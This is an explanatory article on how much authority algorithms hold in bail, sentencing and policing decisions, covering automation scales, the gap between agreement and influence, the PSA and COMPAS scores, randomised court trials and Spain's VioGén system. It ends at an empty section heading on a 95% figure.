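# How much authority algorithms are given in courts, policing, pricing, news, credit and insurance

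## What it means for an algorithm to advise, mediate or decide

Public bodies and companies use algorithms in many decisions that officials, editors, lenders and shopkeepers once made on their own. In the United States, a judge may read a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. Police forces score people on how likely they are to commit or suffer violence. Landlords receive recommended rents, readers scroll through ranked news feeds, and lenders consult credit scores. Health insurers run claims through software before refusing them, and some retailers let software change prices without anyone approving each change.

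The power these algorithms have varies widely. Some give one piece of information to a person who then decides, while others decide the case before anyone has looked at it. How much authority an algorithm has is a separate issue from whether it is accurate or biased, which public argument tends to focus on. An inaccurate score does little harm if everybody ignores it, but an accurate one can still settle cases that the law reserves for a judge.

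### Algorithms, scores and thresholds

Strictly, an algorithm is an exactly specified series of mathematical or logical steps for doing a particular job, but people often use the word for almost any rule that a computer follows. *The Debate about Algorithms*, mathematician James Davenport's summary of the evidence that two professional bodies gave to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2017, distinguishes rules that people lay down from rules that they infer from data. Parliament sets the formula for income tax. Wind chill, a measure of how cold moving air feels, also has an exact formula, but scientists fitted it to experiments. In machine learning, a computer infers the rule from a large set of past examples, called training data, and often nobody can write the rule down afterwards.

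This matters for authority because a person who objects to a tax formula knows who chose it, while someone who objects to a machine-learned rule has to argue about the examples it was learned from, which may record other people's earlier decisions, including their mistakes. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. A car insurer may hide its table of surcharges by occupation from customers and competitors but still be able to explain it to a regulator. Davenport wrote that for many algorithms produced by deep learning, no such explanation existed even inside the company.

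Many algorithms produce a score, a number or grade that sums up what the data suggest about a case, such as the chance that a borrower will stop repaying. A score has no consequences until someone decides how to use it, usually by setting a threshold, the score at which treatment changes. For example, a lender might approve applicants at 640 and refuse them at 639.

When a decision depends on a threshold, a small error can have a large effect. A £10 error in a taxpayer's recorded income changes the tax bill by a few pounds, but a one-point error in a borrower's score can lose them the loan if the score is at the threshold. Some university departments guard against this by rechecking the scripts of students who fail by 1% or less, according to the IMA article. Staff can do this only because they see the mark and know the pass mark. If software returns only "refuse", the people who receive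 that result can't tell whether the applicant narrowly missed the threshold or fell far below it.

Choosing the threshold also requires a judgement that cannot come from the data. A lender that refuses everyone with an estimated chance of default of 10% or more could lower the threshold to 5%. Fewer loans would go bad, but more people who would have repaid would be refused. Whoever sets the threshold decides which of those mistakes is worse, based on values or profits, and that decision applies to every later case.

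### Three roles

An advisory algorithm informs a person, who forms a judgement and makes the decision. A hillwalker, for example, reads the wind chill figure in the forecast, looks at the sky, remembers being too hot last time, and picks a coat.

An algorithm mediates when it selects or orders what a person sees, or sets a default, but leaves the final choice to the person. Someone who searches online for a plumber can ring any firm in the results but will probably ring one of the first few.

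An algorithm has an executive role when its output takes effect without a person judging the individual case. For example, a roadside camera measures a car at 140 km/h, software looks up the owner, and a fine arrives in the post.

This division is a working distinction, and other writers divide the subject differently. *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2016), a review of the academic debate, says that algorithms may "advise, if not decide", and that they increasingly mediate business transactions, government decisions and the way people understand one another, but it gives no formal scale on which to place a system. Davenport uses two categories, "advisory" and "determinative". Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and they describe their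 terms as a working vocabulary too.

Mediation, the middle category, is the most likely to cause dispute. Davenport's IMA article classes the algorithms that choose search results and online advertisements as determinative, since no person picks the advertisement that a given viewer will see. The algorithm does decide which advertisement appears, but the viewer still decides whether to click on it or buy anything. A two-way division between advising and deciding does not account for that remaining choice, or for how far the algorithm's selection has already narrowed it.

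An algorithm's role can be treated as relative to a person. When a social media company ranks news stories, the ranking replaces the choice that a front-page editor would have made. The algorithm is executive with respect to the editor's old job, but mediating with respect to the reader, who can scroll past the top story, look for another or close the app. Similarly, a supermarket chain may use an optimisation program to work out how many lorries should leave each warehouse. The plan is advice to a manager who reads it before releasing it, while the driver is given a route to follow.

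Whether algorithms can be said to "decide" is contested. In *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support*, a working paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue that programs perform tasks and that only people act. In their view, software produces a statement of probability, which someone then has to interpret. They accept that the ranking of posts on a Facebook timeline is a preliminary automated decision, but they trace it to the designer of the ranking algorithm, the data scientist who trains it, and the user to whose behaviour it adapts.

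The argument helps guard against blaming a machine for what its owners chose, but it is weaker on the user's share of responsibility. A reader's clicks change her feed, but she did not choose to have it ranked by clicks. An executive system also has no separate step of interpretation, because someone decided in advance that a certain output would trigger a certain consequence. To say that an algorithm "decides" is shorthand for that arrangement.

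### Degrees of automation

Engineers have worked with finer gradations than three since the 1970s. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate by remote control on the sea floor. Murky water and poor communication links made it hard for an operator at the surface to steer every movement, and computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over part of the work. An operator could, for instance, teach an arm the movements for unscrewing a nut and putting it in a box, then press one button and watch. The practical problem was how much to hand over, and the scale lists ten answers, given here in paraphrase:

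1. The person does the whole job of deciding, and the computer at most carries out the instructions.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
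7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer does the whole job, including settling whether to do it at all, and reports only if its program calls for it.

At both level 5 and level 6, the computer picks the action and the person can block it. The levels differ only in what happens when the person does nothing. If someone is too busy or distracted to respond, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

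The three roles do not correspond exactly to the levels of the ladder. Levels 2 to 4 are broadly advisory and levels 7 to 10 executive, but mediation occurs at several levels. Level 6 mediates by setting a default. Much of what happens near the bottom is also mediation, because a computer that works out the options also leaves some out. A later version of the scale makes this explicit at level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few and the person choosing among them may never learn what was excluded.

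That later version appears in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which also changed what the levels describe. Because a single number for a whole system hides too much, the paper splits the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. For the speeding fine, the camera gathers information by measuring speed and photographing the number plate, and software analyses it by reading the plate and comparing the speed with the limit. A person or a machine then decides whether to issue a fine, and a printer and a postal contract carry out the decision. A police force could automate the first two functions almost completely, leave the third to an officer, and automate the fourth. A risk score for a judge similarly automates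 much of the analysis but little of the decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and this applies even when a person keeps the third function. The officer in the fines office now looks at photographs that the software has picked out instead of watching the road. She will never see the drivers it missed, so the earlier functions have limited her decision before she begins.

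The scale has critics, including Sheridan, one of its makers, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. A common complaint is that on a single scale, human control falls whenever automation rises, which need not happen in practice. For example, a bank customer can automate a monthly transfer and still control it if the bank sends a message before each payment and the customer can cancel it from a phone. The scale is therefore a poor measure of who is in charge, though it describes well how a person and a computer divide the work.

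### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents often reduce all this to phrases about a loop, meaning the cycle of taking in information, choosing and acting. A person "in the loop" must approve each case before the process can continue, as at level 5 or below. A person "on the loop" watches a process that runs without her and can step in, which fits level 6 and, where she can still reverse the action, level 7. A person "over the loop" sets the goals, limits and thresholds and reviews the results in bulk, without seeing individual cases as they happen. Usage is unsettled, and some writers say "over" where others say "on", so readers may need to check what a given document means.

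"In the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" describe a person's role, but not how much attention she pays or how much time she has. Suppose the fines office requires an officer to approve every penalty, and she gets through one every four seconds. She is in the loop, but it would be hard to say that she judges each case. If the office instead sends out 900 fines an hour unless she objects, she is on the loop, working at the same pace. Her colleague over the loop, who decides once a year how far above the limit a driver must be before a fine goes out, may affect more motorists than she does.

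### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority belongs to whoever is entitled to decide under the law, a contract or a procedure, while effective authority belongs to whoever's judgement determines the outcome. The officer who approves a fine every four seconds has formal authority but very little effective authority.

Davenport writes in his IMA article that an algorithm may be advisory in principle, but it decides the outcome in practice if the people using it rubber-stamp its advice. The advice also often comes without any measure of confidence, so the recipient has little basis for doubting it. His example is Paul Zilly, an American defendant whose lawyer had agreed with the prosecution on a one-year sentence. After looking at a proprietary algorithm's score for the risk that Zilly would offend again, the judge threw out the agreement and imposed two years.

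The case shows that a formally advisory score can weigh heavily, but it is less clear that the judge rubber-stamped it. A judge who finds a score alarming and departs from what both sides had agreed is exercising judgement, perhaps badly. Davenport observes that the judge would otherwise have rubber-stamped the plea deal. People can therefore follow an algorithm passively or be actively persuaded by it, and the remedies differ. Those who follow it passively need more time and better reasons to look closely, while those who are wrongly persuaded need better information about what the score can and cannot predict.

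European data protection law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing", which lawyers understand as one made without meaningful human involvement. If a signature counted as meaningful involvement, any organisation could escape the rule by hiring someone to sign. The IMA article predicted in 2017 a lot of litigation about people who rubber-stamp decisions that are advisory only in theory.

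### Agreement and influence

The agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match an algorithm's output, can be a very misleading measure of the algorithm's effective authority. It is easy to compute from records, but people and algorithms often reach the same result for the same obvious reasons.

Take an invented example. A judge decides 100 bail cases with an algorithm's recommendation in front of her, and her decision matches the recommendation in 82 of them. Without the algorithm she would have reached the recommended result anyway in 70. Its influence, meaning the change in decisions that it caused, is the difference:

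82 − 70 = 12 percentage points.

A critic who reports that the judge "follows the algorithm 82% of the time" has overstated its effect almost sevenfold.

Even the 70% agreement rate could be little higher than chance. Suppose the judge and the algorithm each favour release in 80% of cases, but their choices are otherwise unrelated. They would both choose release in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both choose detention in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is high whenever both favour the same answer in most cases.

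The 12-point difference can also understate the algorithm's influence. Without the recommendation, the judge would have departed from it in only 30 cases. If it changed her decision in 12 of those, it did so in 40% of the cases where the two would have disagreed. These may well be the borderline cases, where a defendant has the most to gain or lose from a judge's independent judgment. The 12 is also a net figure, since the judge might have moved towards the recommendation in 15 cases and, out of distrust, away from it in 3 where she would otherwise have matched it. Agreement would still be 82, but the algorithm would have changed 18 decisions.

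A second hypothetical judge matches the recommendation in 95 cases and would have matched it in 94 of them without seeing it. Her agreement rate is higher than the first judge's, but the algorithm's influence on her is only one percentage point.

Nobody can watch the same judge decide the same case both with and without the algorithm's recommendation, so researchers have to estimate what the judge would have decided otherwise. They can withhold the recommendation in a random selection of cases and compare the results, which is the most reliable method if a court will allow it. They can ask judges to write down a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, although judges may then defend the answer they have committed to. Or they can compare decisions before and after a court adopted the system, but they may then attribute the effects of a new law or a new chief judge to the algorithm.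 If a study reports only how often judges agreed with the recommendation, the recommendation could have had anything from a large influence to none.

Influence doesn't measure quality either. Twelve changed decisions might all be corrections or all be errors. An executive system has an agreement rate of 100% because it makes the decision itself, and its influence depends entirely on what people would have decided in its place.

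### Five questions to ask of any system

Labels such as "advisory" and "human in the loop" leave out most of what determines how much authority an algorithm has in practice. Five questions help identify what is missing, whether the algorithm produces a bail score or a supermarket price.

Whoever sets an algorithm's goal and threshold makes part of the decision. A software vendor, a court administrator or a legislature, rather than the judge, sets the threshold for the label "high risk" that the judge sees. The goal matters as much as the threshold. A feed that a company ranks to keep people reading will differ from one it ranks to inform them, even if the same engineers build both.

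Systems differ in what happens by default. If the person in charge is ill, overworked or agrees to everything, either the algorithm's output takes effect or nothing does. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and a designer can move a system from level 5 to 6 by ticking a box in advance for the user.

The right to override an algorithm, or depart from its output, adds little to a person's effective authority if it is too difficult or risky to use. An override may take only a click, or it may require a written justification, a supervisor's consent and a willingness to risk blame if things go wrong, when following the output would require none of these. These burdens add to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

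Decisions differ in how far they can be undone. A shop can refund an overcharge, but nobody can give back a week in jail, and an insurer that reverses its refusal of a treatment after six months may be too late. Whether a result can be undone depends partly on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. People can't challenge a decision they never find out about, such as a news feed's decision to leave out a story.

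Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue that the people who collect and select a system's data, choose its method, interpret its results, and act on them all share responsibility for its effects. Sharing responsibility this widely can make it hard for the person affected to hold anyone responsible, because the official can blame the score and the vendor can reply that the score was only advice.

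## Bail and sentencing: risk scores given to judges

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court officer decides whether the defendant can go home while the case is pending. Because the defendant hasn't been convicted of the charge, judges are supposed to avoid jailing him unless release would be too risky. They ordinarily weigh the risk that he will fail to return to court and the risk that he will commit a new offence in the meantime, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge can accept a promise to return or demand cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released. Defendants who can't find the money stay in jail.

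The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring system that estimates these risks for the judge. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions use it, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Formally, the PSA is only advisory. The judge receives the result as a printout or computer file and may follow, modify or ignore it.

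### How the PSA is calculated

The PSA uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, and six facts about the defendant's record. It does not use race, sex, housing, employment, mental health or drug use. The designers fitted a statistical model to past cases to measure how strongly each fact was associated with missed hearings and new arrests. They then simplified the results into points, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

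Anyone can repeat the calculation with the full set of points tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports courts in using the PSA. In an invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and missed one court date last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never been sentenced to jail or prison.

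| Fact | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
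| Missed court date, earlier | None | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

A second set of tables converts the point totals into scores. Three or four points for failure to appear become a score of 4, and seven or eight points for a new arrest become a score of 5. The violence flag requires at least four points, so the defendant, who has two, is not flagged.

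If he were 23, he would lose both points for age and his arrest score would fall to 4. If prosecutors had instead dropped the pending charge the week before, his arrest score would be 3, but his score for failure to appear would still be 4, because three and four points convert to the same score. The arrest score predicts arrests, including citations and summonses, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do.

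Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts that adopt the PSA to calculate the three results with software, keep them separate, and show the answer for each of the nine facts on the report. Showing the answers lets a defence lawyer spot a conviction that belongs to someone else.

### From score to recommendation

The PSA's points are the same everywhere, but each court system has to draw up its own table matching scores to conditions of release before it starts using the PSA. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this table a Release Conditions Matrix. Earlier documents call a similar local scheme the Decision Making Framework.

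Fresno County, California, publishes an illustration from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research in which a defendant with scores of 1 and 2 is released on a promise to return, while one with scores of 5 and 6, close to the maximum, gets pretrial services. Dane County, Wisconsin, used its framework to recommend either a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or cash bail. A defendant could therefore get help with attending court in one county and be asked for cash bail in another, on identical facts.

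The people who fill in the table decide how likely a missed hearing must be to justify bail, taking into account state law and how many people the county can afford to supervise. The *PSA Scoring App* automates the calculation and includes the local table, so a judge can receive a statistical estimate and a county's policy from the same system. Complaints that "the algorithm" is too harsh may actually be about the table, which a county can revise without changing the points.

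### *State v. Loomis*: when a judge may consult a secret score

COMPAS, the score in Paul Zilly's case, is a commercial product whose owner keeps the formula secret. The leading American decision on such scores concerns Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included COMPAS charts that rated him a high risk, and a caution against using them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge referred to the scores when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

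Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that a sentence based on group statistics was not an individual one, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2016. Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the court that judges may consider COMPAS within certain limits.

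The court acknowledged that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighted his answers, but reasoned that he could check the answers themselves, which came from public records and from him. It also accepted that including sex could make the score more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates. It found no proof that the judge had punished him for being a man.

The point about individual sentencing was harder, because Bradley acknowledged that COMPAS compares an offender with a group of people who have similar histories and does not predict whether he in particular will reoffend. The court answered that a judge has other information and can disagree with the score. The sentencing judge had said that other factors independently supported the sentence, so the score had not determined it.

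Under the ruling, a judge may use COMPAS to help identify offenders who could safely avoid prison, to assess whether someone can live under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. The score cannot justify a longer or shorter sentence. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the court called it "a poor fit" for that purpose. Officials must also attach written warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the result and added that judges must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

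A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), doubted that the warnings would help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. A judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know how large the bias is, or whether it raises or lowers the score in the case before him. The requirement to give other reasons for a sentence protects the judge's formal authority, but he can nearly always find such reasons, and an appeal court can't tell from them what he would have done without the score.

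### The Dane County trial

That comparison is possible if a court withholds the score at random, and Dane County agreed to do so from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to Imai and colleagues, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge got the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

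The interim results cover 1,891 people at their first arrest in the trial. The figures below come from the counts analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) and in an earlier version of the paper (2024).

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
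| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when she didn't see it, and seeing it raised agreement by a net 5.6 percentage points. The PSA made her stricter with some people and more lenient with others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. When she saw a recommendation for cash bail, she still rejected it nearly half the time.

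The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found the same modest shift. Among defendants with an arrest score of 5, like the invented shoplifter, 58% got a signature bond when the court officer had no PSA, compared with 45% when the officer had one. More frequent bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

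These changes had no measurable effect on outcomes. Defendants committed new offenses in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. First, the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail seemed to deter very few people. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail, so better predictions could not have changed outcomes much.

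### Whether the score improved decisions

The PSA might still have helped the judge choose the right people for bail. This is difficult to check because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Randomisation avoids this problem because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge releases more of these people when she has the PSA, she must be demanding unnecessary bail from equally fewer of them. In the counts from Imai and colleagues, the judge without the PSA gave signature bonds to 494 people who then avoided a new offence, or 52.4% of her cases. With the PSA, she did so for 503, or 53.1%. On this simple calculation, the PSA spared 0.7% of defendants an unnecessary bail demand, a difference that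 could easily be due to chance.

With a more elaborate version of this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. They also estimated that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. They found that the judge alone was better than the PSA alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. At lower ratios they could not tell which was better, and they did not find the PSA alone better at any ratio they tried.

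This second finding depends partly on Dane County's table. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%, so a more lenient table would have produced a different comparison. The same paper reports that Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the PSA's inputs, but a test of one older model with one prompt is weak evidence about later models.

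The trial had other limits. The interim results concern cases before a judge who saw some defendants with the PSA and some without. She may have learned how the PSA assesses risk and applied the same reasoning to both groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that earlier cases did not affect later ones in this way. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases could shift the effect such a trial measures.

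### Utah in 2026

A second trial, in four Utah counties, found a similar degree of influence in a very different setting. Utah judges make the first bail decision from files on a screen, without a hearing or lawyers. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they look up. In the trial, they also saw the PSA in a random half of cases. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests.

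In Utah, when judges disagreed with the system's recommendation, they were usually harsher. They required cash bail where the system recommended release without bail in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. They were more lenient than the recommendation in about 5% of cases, with or without the PSA. Judges therefore agreed with the recommendation in about 42% of cases without the PSA and 48% with it.

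Agreement was far lower than in Dane County, but the PSA moved decisions by about six points in both places.

The PSA made Utah's judges more lenient, so the more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed cash bail to be, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked. Their main criticism applies to risk scores in general. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know how bail would change that. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and others would reoffend regardless. Only among the rest can bail prevent a crime, though it may also provoke one. The shoplifter's score of 5 doesn't show which group he is in.

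### Kentucky, and the value of overrides

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it by giving a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after the change. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose slightly. The comparison measures the effect of the whole law rather than the score alone, but it shows that a default can lose influence over the people who are supposed to apply it.

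Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate rating. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the default more closely, but there was also a gap among defendants before the same judge. A judge may know things that the score leaves out, so this doesn't prove prejudice in any one case. But a score that doesn't use race can still widen racial differences if judges follow the lenient default more often for white defendants.

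Overrides could still be worth allowing if judges used them well. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which circulated in 2023 and later appeared in the Review of Economic Studies. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges are stricter than others, so researchers can estimate what would have happened to similar defendants under a different decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to striking events.

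This seems to contradict the Dane County finding that the judge did better than the PSA alone, but the courts and the recommendations were different. The interim Dane County data may also reflect an unusually good judge or an unusually harsh table of recommendations. If judges vary this much, requiring them all to defer to the score would waste the skill of the best, but unlimited discretion would also extend to judges who use it badly. A court could instead show each judge how her past overrides turned out.

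*Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research on judges and risk scores, concludes that introducing the scores has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Release without a judge

In minor cases, Kentucky's administrative release programme lets some low-risk defendants go free without a judge reviewing their case. The judiciary sets the eligibility rules in advance, and court staff apply them. The score is part of an executive system because a qualifying result leads to release unless something takes the case out of the programme.

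Automatic detention on the same score would be much harder to defend. The state needs a good reason to jail someone who has not been tried, but not to leave him free. The Supreme Court also held in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) that the Constitution requires a judicial officer to promptly review an arrest made without a warrant, so a score alone could not keep someone in jail for long. If the programme releases the wrong person, a court can usually call him back or change his conditions, but it can't undo time in jail.

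The argument leaves out the risk to other people. Someone the released person assaults cannot undo the harm either, and had no say in where the threshold was set. This is a reason to confine automatic release to minor charges, where the likely harm is a missed hearing or a petty offence. It doesn't make automatic detention as acceptable as automatic release, since most people with a high score would be locked up for something they were never going to do.

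Automatic release for people with low risk scores can also disadvantage those who don't qualify. If low scorers leave within hours, a judge may start to see everyone still in custody as dangerous. People with old convictions will be overrepresented in that group, including those whose records result from heavy policing. The programme is easiest to justify where people who don't qualify get a prompt hearing before a judge who doesn't count that against them.

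### Prediction and individual judgement

The strongest evidence for risk scores concerns judges' errors. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City, where judges are legally required to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. Judges released many defendants the model ranked among the riskiest and jailed others it ranked as safer. In a simulation, using the model's choices cut missed court dates by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 42% with no more missed dates. If a reduction close to 42% is achievable, requiring judges to decide without scores keeps thousands of people in jail for no benefit.

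These are estimates of what would happen if the model decided. *Man and machine* separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a score predicts anything, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge who sees it decides better. Kleinberg and colleagues answered the second question. The trials in Dane County and Utah addressed the third and found that judges mostly kept deciding as they had before.

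One way to capture the gains would be to let the score decide more cases. But Loomis argued that nobody should lose his liberty because of how other people with a similar record behaved, and the Wisconsin court accepted his premise when it allowed the score only as one factor among several. A defender of scores can reply that judges generalise too. A judge who distrusts a defendant because he missed a hearing is also relying on what such people tend to do, using weights she has never written down and could not defend.

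The reply is right about prediction, but a hearing also lets a defendant explain himself. Suppose the shoplifter missed his court date because he was in hospital. The PSA adds two points to his failure-to-appear score and one to his new-arrest score, whatever the reason. A judge can hear the reason, check it and disregard the missed date. This is a strong argument for keeping a judge where she hears the defendant, but a much weaker one in a system like Utah's, where she makes the first decision from a file that contains the officer's account and nothing from the defendant.

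## Policing: risk scores for domestic violence and for potential offenders

Judges see bail scores after an arrest, but police forces also use risk scores earlier, to decide whom to protect and whom to watch, usually without a hearing or a defence lawyer. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man who has attacked his partner will attack her again, and the police decide how to protect her based on the result. Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of involvement in a shooting, but the department left local commanders to work out what to do about the people on it.

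### The VioGén questionnaire

VioGén began in July 2007. By early 2025, Spanish police had used it in the cases of more than 831,500 women and made over 7.1 million risk assessments, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministry of the Interior, 2025), the current protocol for officers.

The first assessment follows a report that a woman's current or former partner has been violent, whether or not she makes a complaint. An officer fills in a computer form. In a 2022 case described in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the form had 35 questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon, had money problems or had shown controlling behaviour. Officers can answer that they don't know.

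The officer, never the victim, completes the form. The officer is supposed to check the victim's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself, and must produce a result before she leaves the police station. Officers then have up to 72 hours to redo the assessment as they learn more.

The software combines the answers and assigns a level of risk. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, called the formula simple and said it gives more weight to the facts most closely linked to repeat violence, but he declined to disclose it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Without the formula, a woman in Spain can't recalculate her score the way a defence lawyer can recalculate a bail score from the PSA's published points.

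Each level carries compulsory protection, which includes the measures for the levels below it. The review times apply after a first follow-up assessment.

| Level | Main protection | Next review within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Round-the-clock contact numbers, safety advice, and contact by phone or in person; police ask the man to hand in any licensed weapons | 60 days if a court order or sentence is in force, otherwise 90 |
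| Medium | An interview in person, occasional random checks at her home and workplace, and an escort to court if the trip may be dangerous | 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection by officers in person, and intensive monitoring of the man until he stops being an imminent threat | 72 hours |

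The threshold between low and medium also affects how long protection lasts. Police generally keep a case open while the risk is medium or higher. If it is low and no court order is in force, they can close the case once they have contacted the woman, reassessed the risk and judged that another attack is unlikely.

Officers also include VioGén's report of the answers and the resulting rating in the file for the judge and prosecutor. The report can include a warning that the case is potentially lethal or that the woman's children may be in danger.

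### Officers can raise the level but not lower it

An officer who sees signs of danger that the questions don't cover may raise the computed risk level, but the protocol gives officers no power to lower it, either at the first assessment or at later ones.

When VioGén rates a woman as at extreme risk, the rating is executive, because protection follows and the officer can't lower the rating. A low-risk rating is a default that the officer can change. *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025) describes VioGén as a semi-automated decision system.

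The one-way rule makes sense because too little protection can lead to a woman's death, while unnecessary protection takes up police time and intrudes on a man who may have been no further threat. The rule also protects women from officers who don't take them seriously. But officers guarding someone whose risk level is plainly too high aren't available to guard anyone else. A local unit that lacks the staff for a compulsory measure has to refer the problem to its superiors.

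The ministry says the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the software. According to the protocol, VioGén does not learn from results or change its own thresholds, which makes it easier to audit than a formula that keeps changing. But a fixed formula doesn't show whether the officer or the software usually determines the risk level, and an officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it.

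### What the 95% figure means

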